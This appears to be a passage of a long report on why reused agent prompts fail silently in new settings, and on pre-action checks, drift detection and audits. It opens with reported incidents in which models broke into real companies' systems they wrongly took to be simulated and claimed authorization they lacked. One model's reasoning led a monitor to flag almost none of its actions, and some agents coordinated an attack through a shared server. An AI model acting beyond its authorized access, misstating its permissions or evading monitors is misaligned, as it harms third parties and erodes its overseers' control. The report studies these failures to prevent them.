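Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and recognized that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise. In reruns, the model acted on the company's system 69% of the time without a record showing that the business was years old, and 67% of the time with one. The record made almost no difference because the model already believed that the company was real, but wrongly assumed that it was allowed to access the system. A notice that access was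 forbidden reduced the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorized, the model said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had authorized it, it always conceded that it had no authorization.

An internal research model investigated whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model later recognized the name of a real company and stopped its attack, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of the reruns.

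Being unable to quit may have contributed. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its original target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, involved in the January incident, had tried to give up eight times, but another configuration error had disabled the command for doing so.

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements, and it attributed the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the configuration error. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organization, which matters because the September assessment is Anthropic's study of its own models.

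The models' training may be part of the cause. Many training environments are simulations, so a model in training is usually right to assume it is in one. Anthropic suggests that this may bias models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, although it found no single root cause. If so, the model carried over an assumption from training, its own first setting, and the prompt reinforced it.

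A model's assumption that its environment is simulated can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, on the transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to accept that assumption. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was fake. Since it was fake, these rates don't show how often the models would harm real systems.

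Other companies had similar incidents. Meta's Muse Spark model broke into another company's systems, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. A spokesperson promised Fortune (2026) a full retrospective. Willison (2026) quotes a news report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI's case was different because its model got out by exploiting an unknown software flaw.

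The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google therefore clustered around one supplier, much like the invented failures in the four acquired repositories.

### Notebooks that run but give different results

These cases are well documented because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often reused automations fail silently. A study of Jupyter notebooks gives a rough idea. A notebook is a document that combines code with text and saves the output from the author's last run, so other people can rerun the code and compare the results.

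For *A Large-Scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), Pimentel, Murta and colleagues collected 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and tried to run about 864,000 of them. About three quarters failed with an error, often because a software library or data file was missing. The other 24.1% ran without an error, but five in six of these produced output that differed from the saved results. Only 4.0% of the notebooks they tried to run reproduced the saved results.

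A notebook's output can change harmlessly, for example because it prints the time or uses random numbers, so the 20% is an upper limit on silent failures that show up in the output. Still, the figures show that running without an error is weak evidence that a notebook did the same thing as before.

An agent might change these proportions, because it will often install a missing library or search for a file that has moved. Many loud failures would then become successes, but some would probably become silent failures, for example if the agent installed a newer version of the library that calculates something differently. A notebook includes its old output for comparison, while the Friday prompt includes no record of what it did in the repository it was written for.

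### What changes when a model reads the instruction

In all three cases, a recorded fact contradicted the assumption, but nobody checked one against the other in time. Earlier success made checking seem less necessary. The Ariane project treated the guidance unit as proven, and a hospital could point to hundreds of others that used the same sepsis model.

Unlike the guidance unit, an agent can act on evidence that nobody planned for. Anthropic's research model stopped when it recognized a company's name, whereas the guidance unit's alignment function could not have looked up Ariane 5's flight path. But an agent can also explain evidence away, which the guidance unit could not do. Mythos 5 did this for hours, and its explanations persuaded a monitor too.

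Agents are also less predictable. Investigators could reproduce Ariane's failure exactly by feeding the flight data into the same software, so a single realistic test would have revealed it. The research model stopped in the original run but rarely in reruns, so a single test could have been misleading.

Finally, the number on Ariane had an exact limit, and exceeding it caused an error. There is no such limit for when a team has finished with a branch, so if an agent following the Friday prompt deletes a branch too early, no error occurs.

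## Checking an action's assumptions before it runs

Because no error occurs when an agent deletes a branch too early, the agent has to find the false assumption before it acts. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, define what it would be looking for. Let *a* be an action that the agent proposes and *s* the state of its workspace just before the action runs. The action takes for granted a set of predicates φ(*a*), which are statements that are either true or false in a given state. A probe ψ(*p*, *s*) reads the workspace to find out whether predicate *p* is true there. The violations are the predicates that turn out false:

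H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false}

For example, the command `pytest tests/` works only if the machine has pytest and the repository has a `tests` folder. In a JavaScript project, both assumptions may be false, in which case H contains two violations.

An empty H means only that every predicate in φ(*a*) is true. If φ(*a*) leaves out the assumption that matters, the check passes and the action still goes wrong. The methods below differ mainly in how they build φ(*a*). StateMirror, a program by Shan and colleagues, derives it from the text of the command. ACCORD derives it largely from the wording of the user's request, and BLACKSWAN has a model suggest ways the action could go wrong.

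### Checks that need no model

Shan and colleagues first measured how often coding agents propose actions that can't work. In 4,398 runs of an agent called SWE-agent, they confirmed 9,595 such actions, with at least one in 43.9% of the runs. About 43% of these actions got a file or folder wrong, and 42% got a Python module or name wrong. When agents recovered, they took a median of three more steps to do so.

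StateMirror looks for these mistakes in four steps:

1. It converts the proposed action into a standard form. If a command runs a Python script, it reads the script too.
2. It parses the command and code and extracts predicates. The line `from dvc import DVC` requires a module named `dvc` that provides something named `DVC`.
3. It checks each predicate against the files, the installed packages and the harness's tool definitions, without running the action.
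4. It reports the false ones. In this example the module exists but doesn't provide `DVC`, so the agent gets a warning that names the missing item.

When StateMirror can't work out a value from the text, or a probe is inconclusive, it lets the action pass.

The researchers tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions that people had labeled, 1,401 of which assumed something false. It flagged 1,075 actions, 1,011 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of warnings that were right, was 0.940, and its recall, the share of bad actions that it caught, was 0.722. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.817. A check took a median of 1.5 milliseconds. The best of three language models that judged the same actions had an F1 score of 0.604 and took about 18 seconds.

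More than half the actions in this test were bad, so a program that flagged every action would have had an F1 score of 0.717. A live trial gives a better idea of how StateMirror performs when mistakes are rare. It checked 3,829 actions across 385 tasks and flagged 50 of them, 46 of which failed when they ran.

In 288 of the 390 misses, StateMirror failed while listing the assumptions, either because it didn't extract the assumption from the code or command or because it couldn't reconstruct the file involved. Faulty probes caused only 13. Checks on Python modules and names contributed most to performance, and F1 fell to 0.323 without them. Checks on commands and test targets, which matter most for the Friday prompt, caught one additional error, because the test contained few mistakes of that kind.

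StateMirror's main limitation comes from its definition of a mistake, which excludes code that runs successfully but fails the task. Shan and colleagues also found their examples by searching for error messages, so nearly all of these failures would have been visible without StateMirror. In 79 tasks where StateMirror blocked a bad action, the agent took 15.8% less time and used 11.8% fewer tokens, but it solved 48 tasks with or without the check. Agents could mostly recover from these errors on their own.

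### "Insert after line 12"

An action can also run without error on the wrong target. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to insert code after line 12, but someone adds a line at the top before the agent makes the edit. A check that the file has at least 12 lines still passes, but line 12 now holds what used to be line 11, so the agent inserts the code one line too early.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often file edits fail silently, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi defined the correct result of each edit in advance and classified every attempt as a success, a clean failure that the agent could notice, or a silent failure. When the lines in a file had shifted by one, edits that located code by line number never succeeded and silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that located code by function name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time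 even in an unaltered file, because some files contain several functions with the same name.

Edits that quoted the code to be replaced were much safer. If the quotation no longer matched, the program rejected the edit. With exact matching, no edit went to the wrong place as long as the program also rejected quotations that matched more than one place. When it used the first match instead, about 2% of edits failed silently.

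Exact matching is safer, but it applied only 17.6% of edits correctly once the files had changed. Althoubi also built a version that accepts an inexact match if it is very close and clearly better than the next-best match. This version made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits on altered files, compared with 98% for the most permissive matching.

Like a line number, the name `main` gives a location without describing what should be there. An agent therefore can't tell from the name alone that a repository's `main` has been abandoned. If the prompt also described the trunk, the agent could compare the branch with that description and stop if they didn't match.

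A better description of the target wouldn't protect `release/2.x`, because `git branch -d release/2.x` is already valid and identifies exactly one branch. Althoubi's shell command checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands in a test of 9,930 and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, but this command has no error for it to catch. Althoubi points out that such checks test whether an action can run as written, so they can't detect that a valid command will have a harmful effect.

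### Looking for evidence that an action is right

A language model can check conditions that don't appear in the command. *ACCORD* presents a method that pauses the agent before every write (any action that changes the outside world). In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart still holds three other items from earlier browsing, so the obvious next step, ordering everything in the cart, would buy those too.

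When the agent proposes a write, a second agent receives the proposed action, the user's request and the record of the run so far. It copies each constraint in the request word for word and looks for ambiguities, such as a name that could refer to either of two people. It then searches the record for evidence and uses read-only calls to get whatever is missing. In the shopping example, it would look at the cart. If the evidence conflicts with the action, it rejects the action and returns the evidence to the first agent, which tries again.

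This design targets two causes of failure. In 11 of 30 failed AppWorld runs by GPT-5-mini, the main cause was that the agent never looked up the information it needed. In another 10, it had the information but ignored it. On AppWorld's challenge tasks, ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's pass rate from 42.0% to 62.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.4% to 84.2%.

Much of the gain for GPT-5-mini didn't require the second agent. The method also adds instructions to the first agent's prompt to explore the available applications and inspect data instead of guessing, and those instructions alone brought the pass rate to 60.4%. The second agent contributed more on the easier tasks, where it raised the rate from 72.0% to 78.0%. When GPT-5-mini criticized and refined its own actions without looking anything up, its score fell slightly, from 42.0% to 40.1%, which suggests that new evidence matters more than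 extra thought.

### Looking for evidence that it is wrong

Oh and colleagues argue that a wrong action can pass every check that looks for evidence to support it. Their example is a request to "split last night's dinner bill among the attendees". An agent can confirm the amount of the bill and find the guest list on the invitation, but miss a message in which one guest canceled. If the bill was $120 and the invitation listed four people, the agent will request $30 from each of them, when the three who attended owe $40 each. The bill and the guest list are both real, so checking them again would only make the agent more confident. To find the error, it has to consider how the list could be wrong.

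The researchers' method, BLACKSWAN, applies this idea to each write:

1. **Expect.** The model states what the action should accomplish.
2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways in which that could fail to happen. The prompt suggests five kinds: the wrong object, an incomplete set, a wrong value, something already in the environment that changes the result, and a part of the request that the action leaves out. The model writes the list before it looks anything up, so that it can't choose only the doubts that are easy to dismiss.
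3. **Test.** It investigates each suspicion with read-only probes and then confirms, dismisses or defers it. One confirmed suspicion blocks the action, and the agent drafts another.

In one AppWorld task, a user asked an agent to disable the alarms for meetings that coworkers had canceled by email. The agent searched for "cancel meeting" and found two emails. ACCORD's second agent checked for others by searching for "cancel", found no further work meetings, and approved the result. Both searches relied on the assumption that a cancellation would contain the word "cancel". Under BLACKSWAN, the model also searched for phrases such as "cannot make", in case somebody had worded a cancellation differently, and found a third email, titled "Skip this time?"

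Language models don't usually look for such counterexamples on their own. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a version of a classic psychology experiment. In the original, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and they propose other triples to find out what it is. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" may test 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit, because the actual rule is any three increasing numbers. Testing 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is wrong.

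Most of the models mainly tested triples that fit their guess. Three Qwen models found more rules with thinking mode on, which made them reason at length before answering, but a smaller share of the tests they proposed contradicted their guess. Prompts to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate of the six models in thinking mode from 42% to 56%. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

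A confirming test, which checks a case the guess covers, can still show that the guess is too broad. Suppose an agent guesses that the branches on git's list are the finished ones. By examining the branches on the list, it could find that `release/2.x` is still in use. Squashed branches aren't on the list, so the agent will find them only if it also examines the branches that git left out.

### What the direction of the question adds

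Oh and colleagues compared the methods on AppWorld's challenge tasks, using Qwen3.5-27B as the model. The fourth column below is the third divided by the second, as in the earlier comparison of scenarios.

| Check before each write | Tasks passed | Scenarios with all three passed | Chance that the other two pass, given one pass | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 43.2% | 74% | 1× |
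| ACCORD | 63.5% | 48.4% | 76% | 2.7× |
| BLACKSWAN | 84.7% | 72.4% | 85% | 9.4× |

With BLACKSWAN, a developer who saw one variant succeed would have more reason to rely on the other two, although any increase in the pass rate would bring some of that improvement.

The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to ACCORD. Its code wasn't public, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt it from the description. ACCORD passed 69.8% of tasks with the same model in the original paper, and the rebuilt version passed 71.9% when its prompt contained three worked examples instead of one. Even so, BLACKSWAN was well ahead.

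To find out why, the researchers varied two features of BLACKSWAN separately, with the model's thinking mode off. The table shows the share of challenge tasks passed.

| What the model looks for | Written down before testing | Formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Conditions the action requires | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults instead of support added 5.6 points when the model wrote its list first and almost nothing when it didn't. The plain agent passed 48.0% of tasks in this mode, and even the weakest version beat it by more than 24 points. Most of BLACKSWAN's advantage over the plain agent therefore comes from what all four versions share rather than from looking for faults.

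The methods also differ in how they handle doubt. ACCORD's second agent is instructed to "default to APPROVE" if it can't decide, and it rejected 8.4% of the actions it reviewed. BLACKSWAN requires the model to rule on every suspicion, and it rejected 54.4%. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) has a model estimate, before each write, the probability that the action should not run, and the harness blocks the action if that probability reaches an adjustable threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more mistakes but also more correct actions.

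At a standard price per token, BLACKSWAN cost about 45 cents per task and the plain agent about 5 cents. If the Friday prompt cost the same per repository, running it in 40 repositories would cost about $18 a week with the check and $2 without it, a small expense compared with losing a release branch. The cost would matter more for an agent that makes thousands of writes a day. A stronger model can also provide part of the benefit. GLM-5.3-Flash passed 77.5% of the tasks without any check, at a similar token cost to the plain Qwen agent. BLACKSWAN raised that to 83.5% at 8.9 times the cost.

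### The Friday prompt under each check

Nobody has tried these methods on the Friday prompt, so the following table is a prediction from how they work.

| Repository | StateMirror | ACCORD | BLACKSWAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no `main` | Warns, if somebody adds a check for branch names | Doesn't check, because listing branches is only a read | Doesn't check, for the same reason |
| `release/2.x` is on the list | Passes | Probably approves | Blocks if the model suspects that something still uses the branch, and finds evidence |
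| The team squashes branches | Passes | Has no deletion to check, and may approve the final report | Has no deletion to check, but may suspect at the end that branches are missing |

StateMirror would help in the first repository, where git reports an error anyway. In the other two, all the commands are valid.

For `release/2.x`, ACCORD's second agent would copy out the constraint "already merged into main" and rerun git's command. The branch would be on the list of merged branches, so the constraint would hold. The second agent also looks for unverified assumptions, so it might notice the unusual name, but nothing in the request directs it to check the name.

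With BLACKSWAN, the outcome could depend on how the model words its suspicion. If it writes "a release script may still use this branch", it can search the scripts, find the name and block the deletion. If it instead writes "the team may have meant finished branches, not merged ones", it is questioning what the request means. Oh and colleagues tell the model to defer a suspicion that "only reads the task's words another way", and a deferred suspicion doesn't stop the action. This rule presumably keeps the model from endlessly doubting the wording of requests, but the Friday prompt fails because its wording no longer matches its purpose.

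How the expected effect is described also matters. Describing it as "removes six branches that nobody needs" raises the question of whether anyone still needs them. "Removes six merged branches" gives little reason for doubt. The prompt never says that the purpose is to remove unneeded branches, so the model has to infer it.

### Facts, suspicions and omissions out of reach

A probe can't help if the answer isn't in anything the agent is allowed to read. Zhao and colleagues' bound applies here too, because a customer's build system may read a branch every night without leaving any trace in the repository.

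A probe can also return a false result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gives the example of a catalog whose documentation misnames one filter. When an agent asks how many samples meet two conditions, the service ignores the misnamed filter, counts the samples that meet the other condition, and returns that count with a success code. Unguarded agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of the tests. A harness that withheld suspect values cut this to 1.7%, but only by leaving questions unanswered. A probe of a copied skill's assumptions could fail in this way if it relied on the same faulty documentation.

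The methods also can't test an assumption that nobody thinks to question. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies how an agent should choose what to check when each check uses up one of its steps. The method scores each of the agent's beliefs by adding four numbers: how important it is to the task, how closely it bears on the next action, how long ago the agent last checked it, and how uncertain the agent is about it. Song and Cai warn that the last number can be misleading when a model is confident and wrong. For example, an agent that has always worked with ordinary merges may have no uncertainty about the merge method. The scoring also requires a list of beliefs, which the researchers' simulated environments supply, but an agent making its own list might never include "this team doesn't squash".

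After three rejected drafts at the same step, BLACKSWAN runs the next one even if a confirmed suspicion would otherwise block it. Oh and colleagues note that a truly ambiguous request can raise the same doubt repeatedly, because no probe can settle what the user meant.

Omissions were the most common error in Oh and colleagues' runs. They are even harder to catch, because when an agent fails to act, the harness has no write to check. Advani also found that some agents on AppWorld read data, changed nothing and then said they had finished. Such false claims made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signaled completion.

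ACCORD and BLACKSWAN partly address this by treating the call that ends a task as a write. At that point, BLACKSWAN has the model check the request for parts it may not have carried out. It left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. BLACKSWAN rejected the final call in 20.7% of the tasks that failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded, so a rejection is a useful sign of failure, but the check misses most failures. ACCORD's rejections didn't help identify failures, since it rejected 1.8% of final calls in failed tasks and 4.1% in successful ones.

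Checking after an action has the same gap. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a read-only check that runs after each action and returns true, false or unknown, depending on whether the intended effect occurred. If the agent deletes `release/2.x`, the check returns true because the branch is gone. In a repository that squashes branches when it merges them, the agent deletes nothing, so the check never runs. That leaves only the final report to examine, and a scheduled run may end with a message that the harness doesn't treat as an action.

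## Finding failing settings by comparing deployments

An agent that finds no merged branches has nothing to delete and therefore nothing to check. Someone who can see the results from all 40 repositories can compare them. If agents delete about five branches a week in most repositories but never delete any in three, those three are worth investigating, even though each of their reports seems fine.

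Judging runs one at a time can miss large problems. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) describes an OpenAI security test from July 2026 where agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used a shared package server as a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An automated scorer judged each agent only on its own task.

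### Statistical tests for a change of setting

Machine-learning researchers studied this problem before there were AI agents. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) examines ways to detect when a model's inputs have changed, because models tend to fail silently when that happens.

One way to compare deployments is a two-sample test, which measures how much two sets of cases differ, such as cases from home and cases from a new setting. To check whether the difference is more than chance, a researcher can shuffle the cases between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones. Another way is to train a domain classifier, a model that predicts which setting a case came from. If it does better than chance on cases it hasn't seen, the settings differ, and the cases it classifies with the most confidence show how they differ.

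Rabanser and colleagues altered images in known ways and counted how often each method noticed. The best one compared the outputs of an existing image classifier instead of the images themselves. Its detection rate depended heavily on the number of images and the share of them that had changed:

| Share of images altered | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
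| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The domain classifier needed more data than the best method. It detected 21% of all the alterations with 100 images and 51% with 1,000, while the best method detected 47% and 70%.

The harmful difference the Friday prompt makes is too small for these tests to detect. A repository that finishes five branches a week takes 20 weeks to produce 100 cases, and `release/2.x` is only one of them.

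These tests also detect differences that don't matter. In one experiment, the new photographs showed the same objects from other angles. The test detected the change, but the image classifier was as accurate as before. A domain classifier could tell a Python repository from a Rust one by the file names, but the language doesn't affect which branches are finished. To check for harm, Rabanser and colleagues obtained the correct answers for the cases most typical of the new setting and measured the model's accuracy on them.

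*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tries to ignore harmless changes without knowing any correct answers. It generates many variants of a model that fit the model's original data, then measures how often the variant that differs most from the model disagrees with it. The method raises an alarm if the disagreement in the new setting exceeds nearly all the values measured in the original setting. A company could do something similar by asking several agents which branches they would delete, but this comparison will miss the error if they all rely on `git branch --merged main` and produce the same wrong list.

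Even a harmful change can have more than one cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will leave. If many customers' recorded activity drops to zero, they may have stopped listening, or a database fault may have filled in zeros for people who still listen every day. The researchers tried two standard ways of estimating the model's performance after such a change. Each was accurate for one cause, but for the other it was less accurate than assuming that performance hadn't changed. Similarly, a repository may have no deletions because the team is idle or because it squashes its branches.

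Some monitoring systems compare each site only with itself. The 2025 study *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* simulates several clinics and gives each one a detector that uses only that clinic's data. This avoids false alarms from harmless differences between clinics. But a repository that has always squashed its branches will show zero every week, so a detector that uses only that repository's data will detect no change.

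### A profile of each setting

When a single fact decides whether the prompt will work, the company doesn't need statistics. A script can check in a few seconds how a team merges its branches, for example. Before installing the prompt, the company could record a short profile of the home repository, collect the same facts from the other 39, and hold the prompt back wherever they differ.

| Feature | Where to read it | What a difference could cause |
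|---|---|---|
| Trunk name | The repository's default branch | An error, or a list for the wrong branch |
| Merge method | Recently merged pull requests | Finished branches stay |
| Release branches | Branch names and release scripts | The agent deletes a branch in use |
| Test location | The project's automatic test job | Important tests don't run |
| Harness | The scheduler's configuration | The agent receives a different text |
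| Model | The scheduler's configuration | The agent fills gaps in the prompt differently |

A repository's recent pull requests are better evidence of how a team merges than its GitHub settings. The settings show which merge methods the repository allows, but a team that allows all three may only ever squash.

The configured model name can be wrong too. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a service runs the model it advertises. It offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three for creating a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. With 20 such choices, each repeated 50 times, the method distinguished every pair among 36 models, and a check costs under $1 per service. Most changes to the surrounding prompt don't affect the result. When the researchers kept the model and added a system prompt, their method raised a false alarm in 1 of 15 tests,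 compared with 10 of 15 for an older method that compares text. But an added system prompt might contain its own rules about branches, so the company would have to record it separately for the setting profile.

A profile covers only the features somebody thought to include. Russo studied how long agents' pull requests waited in 403 public repositories. Recorded attributes, including the size of the change, the agent, and the repository's popularity and language, accounted for 41% of the variation between repositories. The result suggests that an obvious list of features can leave out a good deal, although waiting time doesn't measure correctness.

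### Comparing what the runs did

Results can reveal a difference between deployments that nobody recorded in the profile. The invented figures below cover four weeks of the Friday prompt in five repositories.

| Repository | Pull requests merged | Branches deleted | Tests run each week | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 21 | 20 | 310 | 0 |
| A | 24 | 0 | 290 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
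| C | 19 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 21 | 280 | 0 |

Repository A merged 24 pull requests but deleted nothing, so it probably squash-merges them. B also deleted nothing, but only because it had nothing to delete. C may be a small project, or its important tests may be outside `tests/`. Comparing the 12 with the number of test files in the repository would show which.

D looks as healthy as the home repository, but one of its 21 deleted branches was `release/2.x`, which can't be seen from the count alone. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent keeps approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them change. A better sign of trouble in D would be a deleted branch that somebody recreates the following week.

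The zeros in the questions column are weak evidence that the prompt works, because agents often don't ask when they should. A single question would be more useful, because if the agent in one repository asks whether it may delete a release branch, the company can pause the prompt in every other repository with a release branch.

A zero is more suspicious in a busier repository. If a repository finishes five branches a week on average, at random times, the chance of a week with none is e<sup>−5</sup>, or 0.7%. Among 37 healthy repositories working at this rate, at least one would show a zero in about 22% of weeks. The chance that any given one of them finishes nothing for four weeks is about two in a billion. But a repository that averages one branch a month will have an empty month 37% of the time.

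The company-wide total hides the problem. If 37 repositories delete five branches each and three delete none, the total is 185 instead of 200. On the same assumption, a total of 200 would vary by about 14 from week to week anyway, so the shortfall would be easy to miss. *WideSWE* (2026), a test of changes that span several repositories, avoids this by counting a task as solved only if every repository passes, so success in 37 of 40 would count as a failure.

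Other features of a run are harder to interpret. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied 660 customer-service runs, in which most failures were omissions. When a failed run was compared with a successful one, the failed run had the longer transcript 74% of the time in airline tasks but 46% of the time in retail tasks. An alarm for unusually long runs would therefore help in airline tasks and slightly mislead in retail tasks. The best signal used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working. It ranked the failed run as more unusual 79% of the time, but this fell to 62% for failures without any tool error.

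Such alarms are even less useful when failures are rare. The researchers set theirs to flag 10% of good runs. With 37 healthy repositories and three failing ones, that means about four false alarms a week and at most three real ones. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person reads first. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of up to 98%, but its method was trained on runs that people had already labeled. A company looking for unknown failures doesn't have those labels.

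Simple counts cost far less than having a language model read each run. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system under development at Rival Research that stores every step of every run in a database, so an engineer can count tool calls or error messages with ordinary queries.

### How many repositories to audit

Somebody eventually has to open a repository and find out whether the prompt did what the team wanted. Suppose 3 of the 40 fail silently, as in the earlier estimate, and an auditor picks *n* repositories at random. The chance of missing all three is

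(40 − n)(39 − n)(38 − n) / (40 · 39 · 38)

The chance of missing every failure is 5.7% with 24 audits and 4.6% with 25, so the company needs 25 audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Ten audits would give only a 59% chance.

This assumes that auditors recognize every failure they look at. If they recognize only 80%, the number of audits needed rises to 32. Even 39 perfect audits would find all three failures only 92.5% of the time, so 95% confidence of finding them all requires auditing every repository. In practice, an auditor who has found one failure usually knows what to look for in the other repositories.

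A profile can reduce the auditor's work. If ten repositories differ in some way that seems important from the setting the instruction was written for, the auditor can start with those ten, in random order.

| Failing repositories among the ten | Audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| All three | 6 |
| Two | 8 |
| One | 10 |
| None | 29 |

In the last row, the auditor runs ten audits on healthy repositories and then needs 19 more among the other 30. The total of 29 is only four more than with no profile. The greater danger is that the company stops after ten clean audits and concludes that the prompt is safe. Auditing five of the other 30 at random would have a 43% chance of exposing the mistake.

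A profile could easily be wrong in this way. A company that worried mainly about test commands might flag the ten repositories that don't use Python, while the three failures were in Python projects that squash commits.

### Introducing the prompt in stages

Companies often limit the damage from a faulty change by trying it on a small scale first, which engineers call a canary release. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) recommends starting a new agent version at 1% to 5% of use. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting at 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and returning to the old version if results get worse.

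These rules don't transfer well to the Friday prompt. Five percent of a large service's conversations come from many different customers, but 5% of 40 repositories is only two. If three of the 40 fail, two chosen at random will include a failing one only 15% of the time. A 48-hour trial also includes at most one Friday. The usual warning signs, such as error rates and complaints, don't rise when a failure is silent.

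Choosing first repositories that differ from one another makes more sense, such as one that squashes commits, one with a release branch, and one from the acquired company. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes the rollout of a new system for a conversational assistant. The system first processed requests without showing anyone its answers, and the rollout then expanded by region and language. The Friday prompt could likewise start by having the agent list the branches it would delete, without deleting them.

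Listing first matters because some effects outlast the prompt that caused them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires each trial to have a stopping condition and somebody with authority to stop it, but warns that restoring the old configuration doesn't undo what an agent has already done outside it. If the company withdraws the prompt, `release/2.x` stays deleted until somebody recreates it.

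### Changing the instruction or one feature of the setting

A difference between two repositories can have many causes, so a controlled comparison changes only one thing. The paired runs of skills described earlier added or removed the skill, and the comparison of nine combinations changed the model or harness.

Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026), in *Skill Issue*, show how expensive such comparisons become when the effect is small. They ran a coding agent with and without automatically written skills on tasks from three repositories, at an average of $0.84 per run. The better of two methods for writing skills raised the average score by 4.9 points. But each repository supplied only 20 to 26 test tasks. To rule out chance with so few, the agent would have had to do better with the skill on four of every five tasks where the two runs differed. The gain could have been ordinary variation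 between runs.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. That figure applies when the baseline success rate is already known to be about 90%. If the company had to measure both versions from scratch, it would need more than 200 runs of each. At Bhardwaj's price of $5 to $15 for a complex run, testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping once the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%.

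A failure that happens every time in one setting is much cheaper to find. For the Friday prompt, the company could run both the original wording and a plain request to "list the branches this team has finished with" in each repository, then have somebody read the pairs of lists that differ. At $0.84 per run, one pair in each of the 40 repositories would cost about $67. In a repository that squashes commits, the original wording would produce an empty list, but the plain request might still find finished branches.

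Changing one feature of the setting shows which assumption matters. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines as checking a relation between several runs rather than comparing each answer with a known correct one. For agents, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the system, so two runs match if they end in the same state, even if their steps and the wording of their reports differ.

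To test the Friday prompt, a developer could make copies of a small repository and change one thing in each:

1. Rename the trunk to `master`. The agent should delete the same branches as before.
2. Squash the finished branches instead of merging them normally. The agent should again delete the same ones.
3. Add a fully merged `release/2.x` that a release script uses. The agent should delete the same branches and keep the new one.

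The developer only needs to know that these changes shouldn't affect which finished branches the agent removes, not how a real team uses its branches. Changing each of eight features separately takes nine copies, including the original. Five runs in each would cost about $38 at Kozyrev and colleagues' average price per run. Testing every pair of changes as well would add 28 copies and bring the cost to about $155. *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (2026) uses all 126 combinations of three harnesses, six repositories and seven conditions. Most of the conditions are deliberate faults, such as a missing file.

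The expected relation can be wrong. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports on about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three language models and warns that a change meant to be harmless can alter the meaning of a request. In a repository, renaming the trunk might break a script that refers to `main`, which would give the agent a good reason to act differently. The comparison also misses any mistake that the agent makes in both copies.

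### When every setting shares the false assumption

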